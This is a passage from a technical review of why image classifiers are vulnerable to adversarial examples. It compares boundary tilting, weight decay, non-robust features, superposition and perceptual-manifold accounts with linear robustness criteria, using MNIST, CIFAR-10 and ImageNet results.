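| 0 | Zero (the nearest-centroid classifier) | There is no tilt |
| 1 | Up to that of the most accurate linear classifier | The tilt can buy accuracy |
| 2 | Larger than that of the most accurate linear classifier | The extra tilt buys nothing |

Type 0 examples remain when the line between the class means is a poor summary of how the classes differ. Removing type 1 examples lowers accuracy. Tanay and Griffin attribute both type 0 and type 1 examples to the limited expressiveness of linear models. Type 2 examples are avoidable, because a less tilted boundary would be at least as accurate. The hard-margin SVM on the half-image problem has type 2 examples.

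Type 1 examples can also be very strong. Suppose the class means are at ±1 in one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.01 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the data are normal and the coordinates independent, the nearest-centroid classifier relies almost entirely on the first coordinate and misclassifies 16% of inputs. The most accurate classifier gives the second coordinate 400 times as much weight as the first and misclassifies 1.3%, but its deviation angle is 0.99 of a right angle. Its boundary is an average distance of 0.0125 from the inputs, compared with 1 for the nearest-centroid classifier. More training data would not correct this tilt, because the second coordinate does predict the label.

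### The overfitting conjecture

Tanay and Griffin conjectured that the adversarial examples of deep networks are of type 2, caused by overfitting and a non-linear equivalent of boundary tilting. Their main evidence is that the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet are faint, high-frequency and hard to interpret, much like those that fool the hard-margin SVM. A linear SVM on MNIST also became vulnerable to similar perturbations when they weakened its regularisation. This evidence is suggestive, but a network could rely on such patterns for other reasons, for example because they are useful for classification.

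If the conjecture is right, better regularisation should make deep networks robust. Tanay and Griffin concede that they do not know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it is possible. Even in linear models, ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, prevented strong tilting only when the model worked directly on pixel values. When they rescaled each MNIST pixel to a common variance before training, the best soft-margin SVM had a deviation of 0.95 of a right angle. Rescaling magnifies the pixels that hardly vary, so a weight that incurs only a small penalty can be very large in terms of the original pixels. The layers of a deep network may distort distances in a similar way.

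Tanay and Griffin treat the rescaled SVM's adversarial examples in that experiment as type 2, which requires a less tilted classifier that is just as accurate. But the rescaled SVM had a test error of 1.2%, slightly lower than without rescaling. If no less tilted classifier is as accurate, some of the tilt may be type 1.

### Weight decay as a test

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain why regularisation should reduce tilting. A linear classifier's score for an image is the image's distance to the boundary times the length of the weight vector. When the weights are large, correctly classified images therefore have almost no loss, and training moves the boundary mainly to fix the remaining errors. When regularisation keeps the weights small, the loss of every image falls almost linearly with its distance on the correct side. Training then maximises the average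 distance, so the boundary turns towards that of the nearest-centroid classifier. For classes of equal size, this average is (D/2)·cos δ, where D is the distance between the class centroids and δ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining them. In a network, the length of the input gradient replaces the length of the weight vector, though it varies from image to image.

They tested this by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every update. The network with stronger decay (0.1 instead of 0.0001) had a lower test error, 1.2% against 1.6%. Fooling it also took larger perturbations, and these looked more meaningful to people. The overfitting conjecture predicts this combination of better accuracy and better robustness. However, the comparison of perturbations rests on ten example digits, and the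 article gives no error rate under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues had less success in 2014 with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in a maxout network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training error stayed above 5%, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit.

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva et al., 2019) provides stronger evidence from a ReLU network with two hidden layers. On MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, weight decay raised accuracy under a 100-step ℓ∞ attack from 53.2% to 87.9%, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.2% to 97.6%. Most of the vulnerability in this case was avoidable with little loss of accuracy, although the network and the task were both simple.

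Accuracy on unaltered digits fell more for a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) started its weights at the average 3 minus the average 7, the nearest-centroid direction, and trained it with weight decay. Its error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was 59%, compared with the 99% that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported, but its error on unaltered digits was 4% instead of 1.6%. Galloway and colleagues maintain that most adversarial examples seen in practice are type 2. Removing type 2 examples should not reduce accuracy, though, so part of the gain in robustness probably came from giving up a tilt that helped accuracy. The errors that remain under attack include type 0 examples, which no reduction in the deviation angle can remove.

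The evidence is weaker for deep networks on harder data. Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not test its account on deep networks. They report that a small network trained with both weight decay and adversarial training resisted several kinds of attack, but this does not isolate the effect of weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares several strengths of weight decay in an adversarially trained deep network. A value of 5 × 10⁻⁴ gave better robustness than 1 × 10⁻⁴ or 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the same accuracy on unaltered images. Regularisation therefore matters in deep networks too, but this result is for weight decay combined with adversarial training. Tanay and Griffin themselves observed in their 2018 article that weight decay seems to help less as models become more non-linear.

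### Do the perturbations carry useful information?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) describe boundary tilting as the view that adversarial examples are a product of overfitting, which better regularisation might fix. They tested whether the perturbations merely reflect accidents of the training set. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a normally trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. Almost all the new labels look wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

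The new network reached 63.3% accuracy, though it should have done little better than chance (10%) if the perturbations encoded only memorised noise. In a second version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so relying on the visible content would mislead the network on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify new images.

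This is strong evidence against overfitting as the general cause. Under the 2016 classification, these networks' adversarial examples look more like type 1 than type 2, although the classification strictly applies only to linear models. Ilyas and colleagues allow that other mechanisms, including boundary tilting, may also produce some adversarial examples. Their result is also compatible with the geometry of boundary tilting, because a boundary can tilt towards a low-variance direction that predicts the label.

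### Tilting without overfitting

Other work supports the geometry more than the conjectured cause. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) deliberately tilted trained networks by making their linear layers more sensitive to low-variance components of the training data. This added vulnerabilities without affecting performance on test data. The experiment shows that an ordinary test can miss a tilt, but not that ordinary training produces one.

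*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares adversarial perturbations with the principal components of the training data, which are directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. The top components contributed very little to the perturbations, as boundary tilting predicts. But the middle components contributed the most individually, so the perturbations do not simply follow the directions of least variance. This is consistent with overfitting, because a classifier can use a direction to fit awkward training images only if those images differ along it. The SVMs that Tanay and Griffin trained on MNIST likewise never tilted along directions in which the data did not vary at all. The finding is equally consistent with the classifier using features that are faint but useful.

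Networks can also be sensitive to directions in which the training data do not vary at all, for a different reason. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when the training data lie in a linear subspace, the trained network has adversarial perturbations at right angles to it. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part of the weights that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting values. Starting from smaller weights or adding ℓ2 regularisation shrinks that part and makes the network more robust to these perturbations. Regularisation can therefore help even without overfitting, so the success of weight decay is weaker evidence that a network's adversarial examples are type 2. The proof covers only two-layer networks, and real images do not lie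 in a linear subspace.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, 2021) proposes a non-linear explanation related to boundary tilting. In this model, the boundary moves very close to the thin region that contains the images early in training, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The boundary stays close to the images because of how training proceeds, whether or not any labels are noisy. Adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

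Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture instead that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. They checked this on a two-dimensional toy dataset, where the robust model's boundary lined up better with the class means. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this exact statement does not hold in more than two dimensions.

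## Explanations that look at what the network represents

The linearity hypothesis and boundary tilting both describe the shape of a network's response. Other researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in the patterns the network has learned to use, how it stores them, and which inputs it accepts as members of a class. If they are right, the linearity of the response may matter less than what the network responds to.

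### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so networks also learn non-robust ones, which an attacker can reverse with a small change.

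The experiment with relabelled images showed that perturbations can carry useful features, but another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on linearity. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained (robust) network uses. For each CIFAR-10 image, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the first image. They then trained a new network on the altered images with standard training. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from a non-robust network. The table gives test accuracy, with attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm.

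| Training method | Training images | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Built from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary | Built from a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training produced a much more robust network when only the images changed, so linear building blocks alone do not explain the usual vulnerability. The linearity hypothesis could still hold if the new images led to smaller gradients, which would protect a nearly linear network too. But the data would then determine the size of the gradients, and the dot-product argument does not explain why ordinary images lead to large ones.

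Ilyas and colleagues accept that the success of FGSM supports the linearity hypothesis, but they give two reasons why it cannot be the full explanation. Some adversarial examples violate the local linearity of the network, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The first means that linearity does not explain every adversarial example, though it could still explain most of them. The second counts against the prediction that curvature protects a network, but it leaves open whether linear behaviour is enough to make a network vulnerable.

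The paper's own theoretical example is a linear classifier. The two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of w·x, with w = Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the variance, so a faint pattern gets a large weight if it hardly varies within a class. Adversarial training replaces Σ with

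Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows from zero as the perturbation budget grows. The added multiple of I makes every direction look more variable than it is, which mostly reduces the weights of the faint patterns.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the most accurate classifier gave the faint second coordinate 400 times as much weight as the first. With 1/λ = 0.1, the formula gives it only 0.12 times as much. The distance from each class mean to the boundary rises from 0.0125 to 0.99, and the error on unaltered inputs rises from 1.3% to 16%. (The formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions, so these figures are illustrative.)

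Both classifiers are perfectly linear, but only one is easy to fool. Linearity lets a faint change in the input move the score, and the data determine whether relying on a faint pattern helps classification. The feature account therefore explains something the linearity hypothesis leaves out, without contradicting its arithmetic.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example either. Ilyas and colleagues point to Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. A network trained on these examples does not learn to classify ordinary images.

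### Perturbations that imitate another image

Attackers can also ignore labels and target a network's internal representation, the list of activations in one of its hidden layers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) searched for a small change to a source image that would make its activations match those of a guide image. They usually let each pixel change by at most 10 of its 255 brightness steps. In one example, the altered picture of a car still looks like the same car, but its activations are almost identical to those of a picture of a dog.

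Most of the experiments used Caffenet, an ImageNet network whose last hidden layer, FC7, has 4,096 units. On 100 random pairs of source and guide images, Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. The altered image was often closer to the guide in FC7 than any natural image was.

Sabour and colleagues then tested whether linearity could explain this. If φ(x) is the vector of activations and J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels, the first-order approximation is

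φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ.

If the network is nearly linear around the source, a perturbation that matches the guide in this approximation should also match it in the real network. But these perturbations never reduced the distance between the FC7 activations and the guide's to less than 80% of its original value, while perturbations optimised on the real network reduced it to 12% on average at the usual budget.

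The pattern of active units, which determines the linear formula a ReLU network applies, supports the same conclusion. Of the FC7 units that were active for the source or the altered image, only 12% were active for both. With the 2013 method, which is designed only to produce a wrong label, the overlap was 39%. In the first convolutional layer, the overlaps were 78% and 94%, respectively. Imitating another image therefore switches more units on or off than changing a label does, although the number of switches does not measure how much the slope changes.

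Sabour and colleagues conclude only that linearity may not explain these perturbations. Their caution is justified, because imitation is a much more demanding test than misclassification. An attack based on a linear approximation can change the label even if the approximation greatly overestimates its effect, but to imitate a guide, the attack has to bring thousands of activations to prescribed values at once. A network could be linear enough for FGSM to fool it but too curved for a linear approximation to yield a good imitation. The linearised search also did not favour small changes within the budget, so it may have taken longer steps than necessary, and the approximation is less accurate over longer steps.

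Untrained networks are also a problem for the feature account. When Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random orthonormal weights, the optimised perturbations again reduced the FC7 distance to 12%, compared with 26% for ordinary random starting weights. An untrained network has learned no predictive features, so its architecture alone can make its representation sensitive to small changes in the input. However, its labels are not useful even before the perturbation, so the experiment measures sensitivity, not misclassification.

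The method was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it sometimes needed changes large enough to reveal traces of the guide. This fits the claim that more input dimensions make attacks easier, but the networks and the kinds of image also differed.

### Superposition

A network may also be vulnerable because of how tightly it packs its features. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activation space. If feature i has direction fᵢ and strength aᵢ, the layer's activation vector h is the sum of all the aᵢfᵢ plus a constant. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But if few features are active on any one input, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

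The overlap causes interference. With directions of length 1 and the constant set aside, reading feature j by taking the dot product fⱼ·h gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ).

The sum is the unwanted contribution of all the other features. It is usually small on ordinary inputs, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels it. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their contributions add up.

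Suppose the directions of 100 features are spread as evenly as possible through 20 dimensions. Their overlaps have a typical size of 0.2. One stray feature of strength 1 adds 0.2 to the reading of another, which a bias of −0.3 suppresses. But shifting the other 99 features by only 0.05 each, with signs that match the overlaps, adds about 1 to that reading.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that this interference could explain adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer four lines of evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. One is a theoretical argument that superposition would explain several known facts about attacks. Perturbations would look like noise because they activate many features that share nothing except their overlap with the target. A network would learn to classify from the relabelled images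 of Ilyas and colleagues because the interfering features are useful. These explanations are plausible, but Gorton and Lewis fitted them to results already known.

The second line of evidence comes from a toy network trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. With a weight matrix W and a bias b, its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Making the features rarer makes the network store more of them in the same space. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions, lowering the probability of a feature being present from 1 to 0.1 across them, and attacked each with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 10% of the average input length. They measured the damage to the reconstruction relative to a network without superposition.

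Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for an attack computed directly from the weights. With a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Making features rarer also changes the data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should hide the effect, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer ReLUs to exploit.

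For the third line of evidence, they reversed the experiment and trained the toy networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained without adversarial inputs. Adversarial training cut the average interference by about half in the networks they compared. The robust networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, which is another sign that the arrangement of features matters.

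The last evidence comes from ResNet18, an image network trained on ImageNet. Gorton and Lewis could not control the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network, which approximate a layer's activations using a few learned features. Denser superposition should make this approximation less accurate. With 8, 16 or 32 features allowed at a time, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error.

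Gorton and Lewis could not think of a change other than reduced superposition that would lower this error. Even if they are right, superposition may not have caused the original vulnerability. A robust network may have dropped non-robust features because an attacker can reverse them. It would then have fewer features to rebuild, and superposition would fall as a by-product of robustness.

If attacks work through interference, adversarial examples should activate more features than clean images do. In the last stage of ResNet18, a clean image activated 126 autoencoder features on average and a PGD example 351, but an FGSM example activated only 128. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD is better at exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer. The FGSM result fits their account poorly, though, because FGSM activated more features in the early layers, but the increase had almost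 vanished by the last stage.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports related experiments on toy models and vision transformers, another family of image networks. The rarity of each feature and the correlations between features determined how their directions overlapped, and particular vulnerabilities could be predicted from these overlaps. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but does not claim that it is necessary.

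### Interference as a form of linearity

Interference relies on the same arithmetic as the linearity hypothesis, although Gorton and Lewis treat the two as separate explanations. Their toy network is linear except for the final ReLU. While output j is active, its gradient is column j of WᵀW, whose entries are the overlaps between feature j and every other feature. The interference an attacker adds is therefore the dot product w·η from the 2014 paper, with the overlaps as weights.

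Without superposition, output j would depend only on input j. Its gradient would have one nonzero entry, equal to 1, so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms would both be 1. With 100 directions spread evenly through 20 dimensions, the ℓ2 norm is √5, or about 2.2. If all the overlaps have the same size, the ℓ1 norm is about 21. By the first-order rule, an ℓ∞ attacker could then move the output about 21 times as far as without superposition, as long as the ReLU stays active.

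Superposition gives the linearity hypothesis a mechanism by explaining why a network would have the many small weights in the 2014 argument, even on inputs unrelated to the feature being detected. When features share dimensions, the network can represent more of them.

The two accounts imply different remedies. The 2014 paper proposed less linear models for robustness, whereas Gorton and Lewis kept the toy architecture, a linear map followed by a ReLU, and used adversarial training to find new weights with smaller overlaps. They expect a different tradeoff, because if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network has to store fewer features and so loses some capacity.

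Interference in a deep network may not stay linear. A negative bias blocks small disturbances but passes large ones on to the next layer. An attack could exploit a sum of small dot products at every layer even if the network as a whole is far from linear over the perturbation budget. Evidence of superposition in ResNet18 therefore does not show that ResNet18 is locally linear.

### The perceptual-manifold account

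In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of belonging to c. If this set fills most of the space of possible images, every image will be close to it, including images of other classes. Salvatore et al. attribute adversarial examples to this closeness.

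To sample the set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it along the gradient that raises the log-probability of c. They keep the pixel values between 0 and 1 and stop when the probability passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

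(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and D if they vary equally in all D directions. The other estimate, 2NN, compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. These distances become more nearly equal as the dimension grows. 2NN underestimates the dimension unless there are a huge number of samples, so it gives only a lower bound for the networks.

| Set of images | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio | 2NN estimate |
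|---|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least about 150 |
| Real ImageNet images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not estimated |
| Perceptual manifold, ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not estimated |

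Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They found a similar gap in CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Even a meaningless string of letters had a perceptual manifold with about as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension was lower in networks with higher accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the recognisable samples were the horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

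To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the perceptual manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For D = 3,072, it is 510 when d = 10 but only 2 when d = 3,060. The second term depends on the ellipsoid's size, so dimension alone does not determine the distance. In the real networks, the measured distance from random noise did increase as the dimension fell, and distances from natural images followed those from noise closely.

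The correlation may not mean that high dimension causes vulnerability. A network's probabilities vary continuously, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, every image in a small ball around it does too. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has the full dimension D, whether or not the network is robust. The estimates instead describe how the samples spread, and the samples begin as noise. If a tiny change makes the network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples stay close to their starting points and keep varying in almost every direction. Short distances to the perceptual manifold could therefore produce a high participation ratio.

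Salvatore and colleagues object that the linearity hypothesis does not easily explain why iterative attacks such as PGD work better than single-step FGSM. They take this as a sign that local non-linearity matters. It probably does, but a defender of the hypothesis can reply that PGD's advantage shows only that the first-order approximation misses part of the effect, and that linearity still provides an explanation for FGSM's successes.

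A defender can also point out that a linear classifier produces the same high dimension. With two classes and a logistic output, the probability passes 0.9 when the score w·x + b exceeds about 2.2, so the perceptual manifold is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Gradient ascent moves each noise image along w until it crosses that boundary. If no pixel reaches its limit, the samples can lose their spread in only one direction, so the participation ratio stays at or above about 3,071 out of 3,072. The figure of 3,060 for an ordinary network is therefore not evidence against near-linearity.

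The linear case also shows that a network can be robust without a low-dimensional perceptual manifold. The SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on clean half-images has a flat boundary that gives each class about half of the space of images. A typical noise image is only about 0.3 from the boundary in Euclidean distance, but a real image from either class is about 35 away.

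## When a linear classifier is vulnerable

Some linear classifiers resist attack much better than others. The SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on clean half-images withstands ℓ∞ budgets below 0.5, whereas a budget of 0.25 made the 2014 logistic regression misclassify 99% of its 3s and 7s. Both classifiers compute exactly linear scores, so linearity alone cannot explain the difference.

### The exact criterion

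For a linear score w·x + b, the first-order rule is exact and gives the smallest successful attack directly. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The label flips when this exceeds the absolute score:

ε > |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of the weight vector replaces the sum:

ε > |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

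The right-hand side is now the ordinary distance from x to the boundary. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) state the same rule for other norms, with the dual norm of the weights in the denominator.

The two thresholds can be far apart. If only one weight is nonzero, ‖w‖₁ equals ‖w‖₂. If all d weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂. In 10,000 dimensions, two classifiers can therefore have boundaries equally far from the data in Euclidean distance, yet one can fail at an ℓ∞ budget 100 times smaller than the other.

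### Two problems with the same best accuracy

Two artificial problems isolate this effect. In both, an input has 10,000 coordinates with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and the two classes are equally common. In the thin problem, the class means are +0.02 and −0.02 in every coordinate. In the concentrated problem, they are +2 and −2 in a single coordinate and zero in all the others.

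If the class means are μ and −μ, the most accurate classifier here takes the sign of μ·x. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) derives the error of the best classifier for any shared covariance matrix Σ:

Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With equal, independent noise, the square root is just the length of μ, which is 2 in both problems because 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. The best accuracy is therefore 97.7% in both. The criterion gives the accuracy of the same two classifiers under attack.

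| ℓ∞ budget ε | Thin problem | Concentrated problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.04 | 2.3% | 97.5% |

In the thin problem, a classifier with every weight equal to 1 gives scores that average 200 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 100. Changing each coordinate by 0.04 moves the score by 400, so the average is then 200 on the wrong side. In the concentrated problem, the classifier has a single weight of 1, and its scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The same attack moves these scores by only 0.04.

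The two classifiers are equally linear and have the same number of inputs. The first is fragile because each coordinate carries only a little evidence about the class, and the attacker can reverse the evidence in all of them at once. This requires changing each coordinate by only a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation of its noise.

The two problems are equally hard for an ℓ2 attacker because one is a rotation of the other. A perturbation of Euclidean length 4, the length of the ℓ∞ attack in the last row, reduces accuracy to 2.3% in both. Boundary tilting does not distinguish them either, because each classifier is the nearest-centroid classifier for its problem and so has a deviation angle of zero.

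### Could a non-linear classifier do better?

Linearity is not to blame for the failure on the thin problem, because no curved classifier can resist the attack either. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) explains why. An attacker can add the same vector to every input of a class, which shifts the class mean. A classifier's error under attack is therefore at least its ordinary error on the shifted classes. With ε = 0.02, the attacker can shift both means to zero. The classes are then identical, so any classifier gets at least half of the inputs wrong under attack.

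*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves a more general result. For two normal classes with the same covariance, no non-linear classifier is more accurate under attack than the best linear one, even if one class is more common than the other. A linear classifier can therefore be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to its linearity. Real images do not follow such distributions, so a non-linear classifier could still do better on them.

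The best linear classifier may change when there is an attacker. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best linear defence against ℓ∞ attacks soft-thresholds the class mean, moving each coordinate towards zero by ε and setting it to zero if its magnitude was smaller than ε. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) reaches the same conclusion in a toy problem with strong and weak coordinates, where the most robust classifier gives the weak ones no weight.

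A mixture of the thin and concentrated problems has class means of ±2 in one coordinate and ±0.02 in each of the other 9,999. A classifier that uses every coordinate is 99.8% accurate on unaltered inputs but only 48.9% accurate under attack at ε = 0.04. Soft-thresholding leaves only the strong coordinate, which gives 97.7% accuracy without the attack and 97.5% with it. Ordinary training tends to favor the first classifier because it is more accurate on unaltered inputs.

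For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues derived a training loss that pushes in the same direction. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss on the worst perturbed version of x is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The formula printed in the 2014 paper has the right sign only for y = 1. The loss is large unless the score exceeds the threshold in the ℓ∞ criterion. A classifier can lower ‖w‖₁ by dropping coordinates that contribute little to the score. Unlike an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁, the loss puts little pressure on ‖w‖₁ once the scores are well above the threshold.

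A linear classifier can have weaknesses other than thinly spread evidence. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on a faint coordinate with little noise, and an ℓ2 attack of length 0.014 reduces its accuracy from 98.7% to 39%.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that when all directions are equally noisy and the classes are equally common, the classifier that is most accurate on unperturbed inputs is also the most robust to ℓ2 attacks. They also prove that when one class is more common, no classifier is best at both.

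### The dispute over the 3s and 7s

The 2014 logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary 3s and 7s and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear model, so almost no digit was classified correctly with a score larger in magnitude than 0.25‖w‖₁. These figures are undisputed, but there is disagreement about what the perturbation looks like and whether it should be called adversarial.

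Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the perturbation as an image and judged it "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin thought its meaning was obvious, because the model's weights looked to them much like the average 3 minus the average 7, as they would in a nearest-centroid classifier. On their reading, the attack makes a 3 somewhat more like a 7, and anyone can see the change.

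Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM on the same task, with an error of 2.7%. To fool it on 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6, or about 0.16 per pixel, which is about 42 gray levels in an 8-bit image. They doubted that such visible perturbations could explain the invisible ones that fool GoogLeNet.

Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of norm. The image that Goodfellow and colleagues judged unrecognisable shows sign(w), which changes pixels with negligible weights as much as the most important ones. Tanay and Griffin used the ℓ2 norm, for which the best perturbation is proportional to w and so preserves the relative sizes of the weights. The ℓ2 perturbation can therefore be recognisable even when the ℓ∞ perturbation for the same classifier is not.

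The criterion also shows how large an attack on a nearest-centroid classifier has to be. Let m be the difference between the two class means. With w = m and the boundary midway between the means, the score of an average image has size ‖m‖₂²/2, so an ℓ∞ attacker needs

ε > Σmₖ² / (2Σ|mₖ|).

The right-hand side is half the average difference between the class means, counting each pixel in proportion to how much it differs. It is 0.5 for the half-images, 0.02 for the thin problem and 2 for the concentrated one. So a faint attack on a typical image fools a nearest-centroid classifier only when the class means differ faintly. The average 3 and the average 7 differ visibly, which favours Tanay and Griffin's reading to the extent that the weights follow that difference.

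Some of the 99% error rate in the 2014 experiment probably came from the classifier's weight vector being tilted away from the nearest-centroid direction. The logistic regression that Galloway and colleagues started from that direction held up better under the same attack.

### Regularisation and preprocessing

Tanay and Griffin varied the classifier's tilt by training linear SVMs on the same 3s and 7s with seven values of C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10 in factors of ten. C sets how heavily the SVM penalises errors on the training images, so a small C means strong regularisation. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle.

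| C | Appearance of the weights | Error on test digits | Type of adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Difference between the class means | Above the minimum | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Fairly smooth patterns | Lowest at 10⁻² | 1 |
| 10⁻¹ to 10 | Like random noise | Rises as training error nears zero | 2 |

To see where the boundary tilted, they took the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the nearest-centroid direction and split it into 27 groups of 29 directions, ordered by how much the training data vary along them. The high-variance directions dominated up to C = 10⁻². At the best setting, the SVM used each group roughly in proportion to its standard deviation. With weaker regularisation, the low-variance directions dominated.

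All seven classifiers are linear and have the same 784 inputs. But if their boundaries pass midway between the class means, an average digit is about eight times closer to the boundary of the most tilted SVM than to that of the least tilted one. This is strong evidence that linearity and dimension are not the whole explanation.

The sweep also weakens one of Tanay and Griffin's own objections. They had argued that visible, meaningful changes fool linear models, while faint, noisy ones fool deep networks. But faint, noisy changes also fooled their weakly regularised SVMs, so a linear model can be vulnerable in the same way as GoogLeNet if its boundary is tilted enough.

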